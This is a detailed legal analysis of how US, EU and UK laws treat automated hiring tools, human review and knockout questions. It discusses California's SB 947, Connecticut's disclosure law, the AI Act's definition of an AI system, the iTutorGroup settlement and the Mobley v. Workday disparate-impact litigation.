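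Using an automated-decision system can violate California law if it harms applicants because of a protected characteristic, and employers must keep related records, including data from the system, for at least four years (Akin, *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025).

The same CV-scoring model can therefore fall under one set of California's rules but not the other. If the recruiter reads all 700 files carefully, the employer may owe no notice under the privacy regulations. The employer must still keep the scores under the other rules, and a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination could use them to compare how the model treated different groups. But without a privacy notice, the applicant may not know that the scores exist.

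Like the Illinois amendment, the civil rights regulations do not give applicants a right to have a person reconsider a rejection. They apply existing discrimination law to software, and that law covers unfair treatment of protected groups, not ordinary mistakes about individuals.

### What "solely" means in California's law on firing

In 2025 California's legislature tried to regulate human involvement in hiring directly by passing a bill nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which also covered promotion, discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools, the trade publication HR Dive reported.

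Its successor became law on 30 September 2026 and will apply from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers only discipline and dismissal and defines an employee as someone an employer employs, so it does not cover applicants. It still shows what legislators accepted as enough human involvement.

The law bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the result. Neither duty applies if software played a smaller part, but the law doesn't define "primarily".

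The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, or with other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says the reviewer will need to look at this other information, but the enacted wording makes doing so optional.

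Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because their scanner recorded 60 parcels an hour against a target of 100, but the scanner was faulty and missed almost half the parcels. A manager who checks the recommendation against the scanner data will see that 60 is below 100 and confirm it. Counting the parcels or asking a supervisor would reveal the fault, but either kind of check appears to meet the legal requirement.

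An earlier, stricter version of the bill required an independent investigation, according to *SB 947* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis for a June hearing. That would have made it much harder for the manager to rely on the scanner data alone.

Human review can sometimes be useful even when the reviewer relies on the same data as the tool. If a similar rule applied to hiring, the data behind a suitability score would be the CV, and a recruiter who read it could well reach a different conclusion. Such review is weakest when the data are measurements that the reviewer can't check independently.

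The law is stronger in other respects. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it, so it can't simply overrule a manager who finds a fault. If someone proves that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must show that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. Colorado puts a similar burden on employers through its presumption of "material influence".

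The enforcement provisions may limit the measure's effect. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 40 people might pay $20,000 in penalties, though a court could also order other remedies.

### Connecticut's influence test

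Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that covers hiring, and its coverage doesn't depend on whether a person took part in the decision. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers a tool if its output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters the outcome". Uses that are "incidental" to the decision don't count.

The employer must notify applicants before it makes the decision. The notice has to include the tool's trade name, the kinds and sources of personal data it uses, and how it assesses that data. The vendor can agree by contract to provide the notice. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the employment provisions concentrate on disclosure and don't require risk assessments. The provisions don't give applicants a human review either.

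A recruiter who read every file could still matter under this test. The employer might argue that it would have rejected the same people without the tool, so the score changed nothing. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and Connecticut has no presumption like Colorado's to help.

The timing of the notice makes that argument risky, however, because an employer has to decide whether to send it before anyone knows how the score will affect a particular applicant. Notifying everyone would be safer unless the employer is confident that the tool will never change a result.

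The duties cover tools that employers deploy on or after 1 October 2027, and "deploy" means to put into use. An employer that starts using a ranking model in September 2027 could therefore claim it never has to send a notice. The state could answer that the employer deploys the model again with each new decision, but the text is unclear on this point.

### Two approaches compared

| Law | Can human involvement remove duties? | Does a rejected applicant get a human reviewer? |
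|---|---|---|
| Illinois: Video Interview Act | Yes, the duty to report race and ethnicity | No |
| Illinois: Human Rights Act amendment | No | No |
| California: privacy regulations | Yes, all the duties for automated decisions | Only if the employer offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |
| California: civil rights regulations | No | No |
| Connecticut: Public Act 26-15 | Only if the tool no longer meaningfully alters the outcome | No |

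Exempting human decisions gives employers a reason to involve people, but only as much as the test requires. In Illinois, having someone glance at a CV for ten seconds may be enough. California's three conditions require considerably more, and applicants benefit when an employer honestly meets them, because a competent person considers each applicant before the decision. However, as in New York City and Colorado, employers judge for themselves whether they meet the test.

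Regulators enforcing laws that ignore human involvement don't have to reconstruct what a recruiter was thinking. For this reason, the Illinois amendment and California's civil rights regulations protect better against discrimination. But they also remove a legal reason for genuine review. An Illinois employer that spends 58 hours reading 700 files properly must give the same notice as one that reads 50. The careful review may reduce the employer's risk of a discrimination claim, but only if its recruiters are less biased than the model.

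Neither approach does much to help a qualified applicant whom the software has misjudged for some innocent reason. That applicant needs a person to look at the CV again. A state could require employers to do this on request, even if their recruiters were already involved. Colorado will require it from January, to the extent commercially reasonable.

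## Do knockout questions and keyword filters fall outside these laws?

An employer can avoid some of these laws by using software too simple for them to cover, even if no person is involved in the decision. Fixed rules, such as knockout questions and basic keyword filters, generally fall outside the EU's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, and probably outside the Illinois Human Rights Act amendment. The GDPR, Colorado's new law and California's two sets of regulations aren't limited to AI, so they can apply to fixed rules.

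### How a fixed rule rejects people

In the 1,000-applicant example, a knockout question removed 300 people before the model scored anyone. A stricter question could have removed 700. Writing the question takes a person a few minutes, and each rejection after that takes no human time.

The 650 people the model ranked below fiftieth stayed on a list, and a recruiter with time could still have opened some of their files. A knockout question can remove an application from the list entirely. It also has the same effect on everyone who gives the same answer, including people its author never thought about, such as an applicant who is a month short of the required five years' experience or one who did the same work for ten years as a volunteer.

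A basic keyword filter that passes only CVs containing the word "Python" works in much the same way. Other filters have learned from large numbers of CVs that "developer" and "software engineer" mean nearly the same thing. The two kinds may look the same to a recruiter, but several laws treat them differently.

### What "infers" means in the EU's AI Act

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It must be able to work with some independence from people, but it doesn't have to keep learning once in use. Recital 12 excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

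The European Commission announced non-binding guidelines on this definition in February 2025 (*Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025), and its final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July. Under the guidelines, a system can "infer" by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only follows fixed human rules, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, is "basic data processing". The Commission's example is a database query that finds every customer who bought a particular product last month. A knockout question and a filter that looks for "Python" do the same kind of thing.

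More elaborate filters are harder to classify. The Commission counts early medical "expert systems" as AI because the software drew its own conclusions from a patient's symptoms, even though people wrote down all the knowledge it used. Suppose a vendor's staff compile a table of 2,000 related job titles and skills, and the software uses it to work out that a former ward sister has managed staff. The vendor can argue that this is not AI because people defined every rule, but a regulator can reply that the software reasons from encoded knowledge, which recital 12 also mentions as a form of inference.

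The guidelines also exclude systems that improve or speed up "well established" methods such as logistic regression, which can predict a yes-or-no outcome from weighted factors. A vendor whose CV score uses logistic regression would have a weak claim to this exclusion, because the Commission's examples concern faster calculations in fields such as weather forecasting. The guidelines also classify a spam filter trained on labelled emails as AI, and a CV score trained on past hiring decisions learns in the same way.

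Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that Article 3(1) leaves many questions open and that recital 12 doesn't fully answer them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties thought the guidelines did little to help, and titled its 2025 piece *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. The Commission rejects any exhaustive list and wants each system assessed separately. In practice the vendor makes that assessment first, as it does for the high-risk exemptions.

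### New York City and Illinois

New York City's statute covers tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023) quotes it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gave all four terms a single definition in its rules, which is narrower than ordinary English, where "data analytics" could include counting keywords. Under the rules, the technique must produce a prediction or classification, and a computer must at least partly identify the inputs and how much each one matters, in order to improve accuracy.

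The law covers a keyword filter if the software chose the keywords by comparing the CVs of people the employer had hired and rejected. If a recruiter chose the keywords and their weights, the law doesn't apply, because the computer identified neither. This is true even though the department's examples of a tool's output include sorting CVs by keywords.

An earlier draft was even narrower because it also required the model's inputs and parameters to be refined through a process such as cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training. The final rule dropped this condition, according to National Law Review's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Mike Fetzer, who commented on the draft, wanted the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to remove "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from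 the law so that it would focus on AI and machine learning.

A knockout question would easily meet the city's other test for coverage, which is how much weight the tool's output carries in the decision, because the employer considers nothing else. The employer avoids the bias audit only because a person wrote the rule.

Illinois uses almost the same definition as the EU, including the word "infers", but its statutory definition has no exclusion like the one in recital 12. That could matter because "infer" also has a broader meaning. The European Commission cites an international technical standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises to a conclusion, and a premise can be a rule. Even a knockout question infers on that definition. It concludes that an applicant fails from two premises: anyone with less than five years' experience fails, and this applicant has less.

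Seyfarth calls the Illinois definition "exceptionally broad", but it is probably better read as excluding knockout questions. To be covered, a system must infer how to generate its output, and with a knockout question a person has already specified the output for each answer.

The rules that Illinois proposed and then withdrew left it unclear whether an employer would have to give notice of a basic keyword filter. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) would generally have required notice when employers used AI to screen CVs "for particular terms or patterns". But it exempted databases and spreadsheets unless an employer used them to infer something about an employment decision.

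### Laws that also cover ordinary software

Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to generate information that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The definition does not use the word "infers". According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026), it covers many technologies that employers used long before the recent growth of AI.

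The law has exclusions, but few of them fit a knockout question:

- **Databases.** The system that stores the applications may be a database, but the rejection comes from a rule that acts on the stored answers.
- **Spreadsheets.** The exclusion covers only spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning or large language models. If a recruiter reads a column of figures and decides whom to interview, the spreadsheet is exempt. If a formula marks people "reject" and the employer emails them automatically, it isn't.
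- **Narrow procedural tasks.** An employer could argue that a yes-or-no rule draws no inference about anyone. On the natural reading, though, the task must also not materially influence the decision, and a knockout question settles it.

Keyword filters are more likely to fall outside the law, because it also excludes "search", and looking for "Python" in a CV database is clearly a search. The word appears in a list with advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, which suggests that the legislature was thinking of consumer websites, but the text doesn't limit the exclusion to those sites.

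California's civil rights regulations are just as broad. They cover computational processes that may use "algorithms, statistics, and/or other data processing techniques", according to Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems*. The California Civil Rights Council also confirmed that, under the regulations, automated tests or questions that draw out information about a disability may be unlawful medical inquiries. An employer therefore takes a risk by automatically rejecting anyone who answers "no" to "Can you stand for eight hours?", even if the software is simple.

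A question that rejects people with nobody involved also falls under California's privacy regulations, since it replaces human decision-making.

Under the GDPR, the only technical test is whether the processing is automated. An employer could still argue that a fixed rule makes no "decision", because a person decided everything when they wrote it. The UK's ICO largely accepts this argument for simple rules, but the broad reading of "decision" in SCHUFA makes it harder to use in the EU.

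### One wrong answer under eight sets of rules

Suppose an applicant answers "no" to "Do you have five years' experience?" and is rejected within a minute, before any person has seen the application. Suppose also that each law in the table covers the employer and the job, and that its rules have started to apply.

| Law | Technology it covers | Does it cover this rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Any automated processing | Yes, probably |
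| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Any automated processing, but the ICO doesn't count simple human rules as decisions | No, on the ICO's view |
| EU: AI Act | Systems that infer how to generate outputs | No |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | Tools whose inputs and weights a computer at least partly identified | No |
| Illinois: Human Rights Act amendment | Systems that infer how to generate outputs | Probably not |
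| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Any computation on personal data that helps someone decide | Yes |
| California: privacy regulations | Technology that replaces human decision-making | Yes |
| California: civil rights regulations | Any computational process that makes or facilitates a decision | Yes |

The four laws that apply protect the applicant in very different ways. In the EU, the employer needs an exception to the prohibition on solely automated decisions. In Colorado, the employer must explain the rejection, and the applicant can ask for a person to review it. A review could help someone who misread the question but whose CV shows six years' experience. California's privacy regulations may entitle the applicant only to notice and information, and its civil rights regulations help only if the question discriminates unlawfully.

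### When a language model fills in the answer

Now suppose the applicant never sees the question. They upload a CV, a language model reads it and enters "no" under "five years' experience", and the same fixed rule rejects them.

Four results change. In the EU, the AI Act applies because the software no longer follows only rules that people defined. The software is a high-risk hiring tool because its purpose is to filter applications. The vendor might describe the model as a CV reader that merely prepares data, and the rejection rule as ordinary software. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the two parts would probably count as one system. That approach would be harder to apply if the employer bought the CV reader from one vendor and set up the rule in another vendor's application form, since neither vendor would have supplied the whole system.

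New York City's law would probably apply too, because the model classified the applicant, a computer set the model's weights during training, and the employer relies on nothing else. The employer's best defence is that the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection excludes tools that only translate or transcribe text, such as software that converts a CV from a PDF. Copying job dates from a CV is close to transcription, but deciding whether two part-time jobs and a year of freelance work add up to five years' experience is classification.

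Illinois's amendment would apply because a language model infers its output. In the UK, the ICO's reason for disregarding simple rules no longer holds, since the result depends on the model's assessment as well as a rule that a person wrote. The applicant should therefore receive the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

The results under the GDPR, Colorado's law and both sets of California regulations stay the same, because those laws already covered the fixed rule.

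The change is justified. In the first version, the applicant supplied the answer and could be expected to know whether it was true. In the second, the model may have missed a job or misread a date, and the applicant may not know why they failed.

An employer could reduce this risk by showing applicants the model's answer and letting them correct it before they submit the form. It might then argue that it relied on the applicant's own statement, as in the first version, and so falls outside New York City's law. That argument is reasonable if the form makes clear that the answer matters. It is much weaker if the answer is one of 40 fields filled in by the software and the applicant just clicks "confirm" at the bottom, because that click involves no more scrutiny of the tool's output than a recruiter's bulk click.

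### iTutorGroup's age rule

A rule that falls outside the AI laws can still break ordinary discrimination law. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, alleged that in 2020 iTutorGroup programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

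According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.*, the software rejected a woman who gave her real date of birth. She discovered the problem when she applied again with a later date and got an interview.

The agency sued in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, and a federal judge approved a settlement in September 2023. The EEOC (2023) said iTutorGroup had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The company agreed to pay them $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 each. It also agreed not to ask applicants for their date of birth before offering them a job. By then it had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but if it starts again, it must invite the rejected applicants to interview.

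The settlement is not a court ruling on the facts. Norton Rose Fulbright's *EEOC's first settlement in AI hiring discrimination* (2023) reports that iTutorGroup denied all the allegations. The two sides had planned to dispute whether the tutors were employees.

A rule that only compares an applicant's age with a cutoff isn't AI under the EU's definition and wouldn't require a bias audit in New York City. The EEOC alleged such a rule in a case that Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called the agency's first AI discrimination lawsuit over hiring. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act applies regardless of the technology, so the EEOC didn't have to prove that the software used AI.

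### Should the laws leave simple rules out?

The case for excluding simple rules is that they are old, transparent and easy to check. An employer can read a knockout question and know exactly whom it will reject, but may need an expert and thousands of past applications to learn the same about a model. Many of these questions also reflect real requirements, such as a nursing licence, and auditing a licence check every year would cost money and reveal little. If every web form with a compulsory answer counted as AI, regulators would have less time for tools that are hard to understand.

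A written rule can also be fairer than a recruiter's quick judgment. One commenter told the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that traditional recruiters scan a CV for ten seconds and record no reason for rejecting it. An employer that rejects someone for scoring 10 per cent on a Python test can at least give the score as the reason.

But a rule is transparent only to people who can see it. The woman who applied to iTutorGroup had to guess the rule and submit a false date of birth to confirm it, and the other applicants may never have suspected anything. An applicant who answers "no" to a question about experience usually can't tell whether the answer ended the application or was one of many things a recruiter weighed. Laws that exclude fixed rules make this worse, because they also exempt employers from notifying applicants about those rules.

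Vendors can also relabel their tools. Suppose a vendor trains a model on past hiring decisions, finds that ten keywords explain most of its results, and has an employee type those keywords and their weights into an ordinary filter. The vendor might then advertise the product as "rule-based, no AI". That label shouldn't exempt it from the law in the EU, because the European Commission looks at how a system was built as well as how it runs, and a model helped define these rules. It shouldn't exempt it in New York City either, since a computer identified the keywords and their weights. But an employer or inspector looking at the finished product would see only a list of ten words, and any bias in the old decisions would carry over into the filter.

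The argument for exclusion is therefore persuasive for audit and oversight requirements, but not for notice requirements. If a rule is as simple as its defenders claim, an employer can explain it in one sentence beside the question: "If you answer no, we will not consider your application." Some applicants would lie to pass, but the employer can check the answers of the few people it decides to interview.

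## Does a human final decision protect employers and vendors from discrimination claims?

A human final decision does not by itself protect an employer from a disparate impact claim, which alleges that a neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Applicants who suspect a scoring model are more likely to bring this claim than to allege intentional discrimination. The EEOC accused iTutorGroup of programming an age limit into its software, which would be intentional, but few hiring tools contain such a rule. The law on vendors is less settled. A federal judge in California has let applicants sue the vendor Workday, but no court has yet held that its tools discriminate.

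### The four steps of a disparate-impact claim

The US Supreme Court recognised these claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). In 1991 Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A claim under Title VII has up to four steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice, such as using a model's score to choose whom to interview.
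2. The applicant shows, usually with statistics, that this practice causes a significant disparity between groups.
3. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
4. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

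An employer that uses a model to score CVs might try to show that people with high scores do better at the job. The applicant might then propose the same model without one factor, such as unbroken employment, that lowers women's scores and does little to improve the model's predictions.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act is easier on employers. They need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and they don't lose merely because a less discriminatory method exists.

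These steps are the same whether software or a person applied the practice. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court let a Black bank employee challenge promotion decisions that supervisors had made using their own judgement rather than formal criteria. The Court reasoned that if subjective decisions were exempt, employers could add a brief interview to a biased test, call the combination subjective, and give the test almost as much weight as they liked. Much the same problem arises when a recruiter glances at each CV with the software's score on the screen.

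Under Title VII, if the parts of an employer's decision-making process can't be separated for analysis, an applicant may challenge the whole process as one practice. An applicant could use this rule against an employer that says its recruiters mix the score with their own impressions so thoroughly that nobody can isolate the score's effect.

### Why a fair final result is no defence

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. Managers then chose among those who passed, considering their past work, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and tried to promote Black candidates. Black candidates passed the test at a lower rate than white candidates but were promoted at a higher rate overall.

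The table compares that case with a version of the 1,000-applicant example in which the model ranks 350 women and 350 men. The model puts 10 women and 40 men in the top 50, and the recruiter interviews five women and five men.

| Group | Passed the first stage | Chosen at the end |
|---|---|---|
| *Teal*: Black candidates | 26 of 48 (54%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| *Teal*: white candidates | 206 of 259 (80%) | 35 of 259 (14%) |
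| Hiring tool: women | 10 of 350 (3%) | 5 of 350 (1.4%) |
| Hiring tool: men | 40 of 350 (11%) | 5 of 350 (1.4%) |

Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The agency pointed to its final promotion figures, but the Supreme Court rejected this "bottom line" defence by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so the agency couldn't make up for a discriminatory test by treating other Black candidates well. The agency could still try to prove that the test was job-related.

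The four dissenting judges thought it inconsistent to prove discrimination with group statistics and then ignore the group's final result. They also feared that employers would drop tests altogether or turn to quotas. The concern about incentives is reasonable, because an employer that knows its test is imperfect should have a reason to correct for the flaws later in the process, but that correction helps only the people who get that far.

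In the hiring example, the recruiter chose women and men at equal rates, but 340 women had no chance of an interview. Under *Teal*, the employer can't answer their claim by pointing to the five women it interviewed. It could argue that failing the agency's test ended a candidacy, whereas a low rank only moves someone down a list. That difference would matter if the recruiter sometimes read past the first 50 candidates, but if the recruiter always stops there, ranking 51st or lower also ends a candidacy.

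### What Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his account. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and was rejected every time. One rejection was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements mirrored those of the contract work he was already doing there. Another arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

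Mobley claims that Workday's tools learned from biased data, and that the personality tests some employers used disadvantaged people with mental health conditions. He sued for intentional discrimination based on race and age, and for disparate impact based on race, age and disability.

These are allegations. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and considers only whether they would support a claim. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint even on that basis in January 2024, and he filed a more detailed one a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

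The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read his application, but it doesn't show what rejected him. A knockout question written by the employer could have rejected him just as quickly.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

The federal discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed only that Workday was not an employment agency. An employment agency "procures" workers, meaning it finds them for an employer, but Mobley had found the vacancies himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied.

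But the statutes also define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Other appeals courts had applied these words to outside companies that take over functions employers traditionally perform. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin saw no reason to treat Workday differently because software did that job instead of a person.

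At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, which employers then use without knowing. The lawyer accepted that the employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew what the tool did. Lin reasoned that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. The EU's Court of Justice had the same concern in SCHUFA.

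Lin also said that the seller of a spreadsheet program is not the agent of an employer that uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, because the seller takes no part in the decision. On that reasoning, Workday shouldn't be liable as an agent for a knockout question that its customer wrote.

The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them, but she let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The employers could still be liable too, since a company can't escape discrimination law by delegating its hiring.

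The ruling on agents comes from one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. When Lin ruled, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had not addressed whether an outside company can be liable as an employer's agent.

### How the court treated the argument that customers decide

In February 2025 Mobley asked to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants too. On 16 May the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed this in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), for people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The test at this stage is lenient, and certification means only that potential members receive a notice and can choose to join.

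Workday first argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin checked this against the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match. The tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person rated "low" could well have been denied a recommendation, even if the tool can't reject anyone by itself. Mobley argued that the software took part in the decision, which it can do without making the decision alone.

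Workday also argued that its customers choose whether to switch the AI features on and can ignore them. Lin answered that the group already excluded applicants whom the AI never assessed. It includes only people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, with a result short of a recommendation. That result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

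The weight each employer gave the result didn't matter yet, because the alleged harm was having to compete on unequal terms. An applicant can suffer that harm even if a recruiter reads every file, and even if a better-qualified applicant would have got the job anyway.

Lin postponed ruling on Workday's best factual argument, that its AI merely carries out each employer's preferences. If the company can show this, it can ask her to break up the group. In July 2025 she added applicants assessed by HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she postponed that question too.

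### The 2026 rulings and the pending motions

On 6 March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. HR Dive reports that Workday had relied on Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants expressly. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks the ruling changed little, because courts have accepted such claims for years.

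She understates the disagreement. The full benches of the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have both reached the opposite conclusion, so an applicant in Chicago or Atlanta couldn't bring the same claim in a local federal court. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, so the disagreement could still decide the age claims on a later appeal.

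On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed, rejecting Workday's argument that an agent's liability must depend on its customers' liability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, under which an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Applicants who live outside California can also use the state's law, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. The plaintiffs had also argued that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools on its own job applicants. Lin struck out that theory only because they had added it without permission.

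In September the applicants asked Lin to certify classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argued that individual suits would be unrealistic because of the case's cost and complexity (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. The company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. So far Lin has decided which claims may go forward and who may join them, but not whether the tools harm any group disproportionately.

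### If recruiters see only recommended candidates

In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson says that the company's AI recruiting tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The spokesperson also says that the tools assess only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability.

A disparate-impact claim can succeed even if the tools ignore protected traits, because such claims are about neutral practices. A model that never sees an applicant's age can still give low scores to people whose CVs mention software from the 1990s.

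The statement about control is true in one sense, since the employer buys the software, turns on its features and chooses whom to hire. But if the recruiter in the 1,000-applicant example sees only the 50 people the tool recommends, the recruiter makes no decision about the other 650. Someone at the company decided to rely on the tool, but without knowing whom it would leave out.

An employer's use of automated recommendations to choose whom to interview can support a discrimination claim, even if a human makes the final hiring decision. Relying on the recommendations is a "particular employment practice" under Title VII, and under *Connecticut v. Teal* the employer cannot excuse it by showing that the later interviews were fair.

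The vendor's position depends on whether the tool assessed the applicants or only applied the employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet would. Workday can argue that Candidate Skills Match is closer to a spreadsheet, because the employer lists the required skills in the job posting. The applicants can reply that the employer never specified what counts as a match. If the posting requires "people management" and a CV lists "ran a ward of 12 nurses", the tool judges whether the two correspond.

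How often recruiters work only from recommendations is a separate question of fact. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday says most of its customers never used the skills-matching tool. If so, people or other software may have rejected many members of the age group.

### What a human decision can still change

A real human decision can break the causal link between the ratings and the disparity. If recruiters read all 700 files without seeing the ratings, the ratings can't have caused any rejection. If recruiters did see them, applicants need to show that outcomes tracked the ratings.

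Applicants have little access to the data that would show this. Law360 reported in June that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but without that data the applicants will have to build their own statistics from employers' records.

If the disparity comes from the human decision-makers, the vendor may escape liability but the employer doesn't, because *Watson* also covers recruiters' judgements. Under the EEOC's regulations on age claims, limiting supervisors' discretion to judge people subjectively counts in an employer's favour, so more human judgement can weaken its defence.

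Human decisions also make it harder to prove a common practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women because local managers had used their own discretion over pay and promotion, and nothing linked their decisions. The Court accepted that a biased test given to every applicant would count as a common practice.

Each side in *Mobley* can use part of that judgment. The applicants say Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday replies that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each configures the features for itself. It also says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data.

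Workday's argument is more persuasive here than on liability. The Fetch feature searches for past applicants whom a recruiter might consider for a new vacancy, while Spotlight measures how well a current application fits the job. Fetch can disadvantage someone who never applied for the vacancy, and it is hard to see how one set of statistics could cover both tools. Lin could deal with this by certifying separate groups for separate tools.

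If Workday wins on this point, the court won't have found the company's tools fair. Workday has asked Lin to dismiss, without prejudice, the age claims of the people who joined the case, so each of them could still sue alone. Few people can pay for a statistical expert to contest one rejection. Differences between recruiters at thousands of companies could therefore protect a vendor in practice, even if the review at many of those companies was nominal. They would protect a single employer less, because its applicants usually face the same tool and recruiters with the same instructions.

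Finally, human decisions can create defences against particular applicants. Workday has pointed out that Mobley and the others lacked the minimum qualifications for some jobs, sometimes left signs of their age off their applications, and received some interviews or offers. Lin noted that such facts could affect each person's compensation. These facts don't settle whether the tool disadvantages older applicants as a group. A court could therefore order a vendor to change its tool but award nothing to an applicant whom a recruiter had good reason to reject.

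### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC used to support this kind of claim. It filed a brief on Mobley's side before the July 2024 ruling, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws. The guidance on hiring algorithms that the EEOC had cited in the case has since been deleted.

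A lawyer on the Duane Morris podcast said that the order outlawed the theory "at least insofar as EEOC actions". The qualification is needed because a president can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the four steps, courts must still apply them, and private applicants can still sue. Lin certified the age group three weeks after the order. The order also doesn't cover intentional discrimination, so the EEOC could bring another case like iTutorGroup.

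Applicants have nevertheless lost the help of the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins and can sue at public expense. A private applicant must find a lawyer willing to take the risk, so the dispute over class certification matters more than it did before the order.

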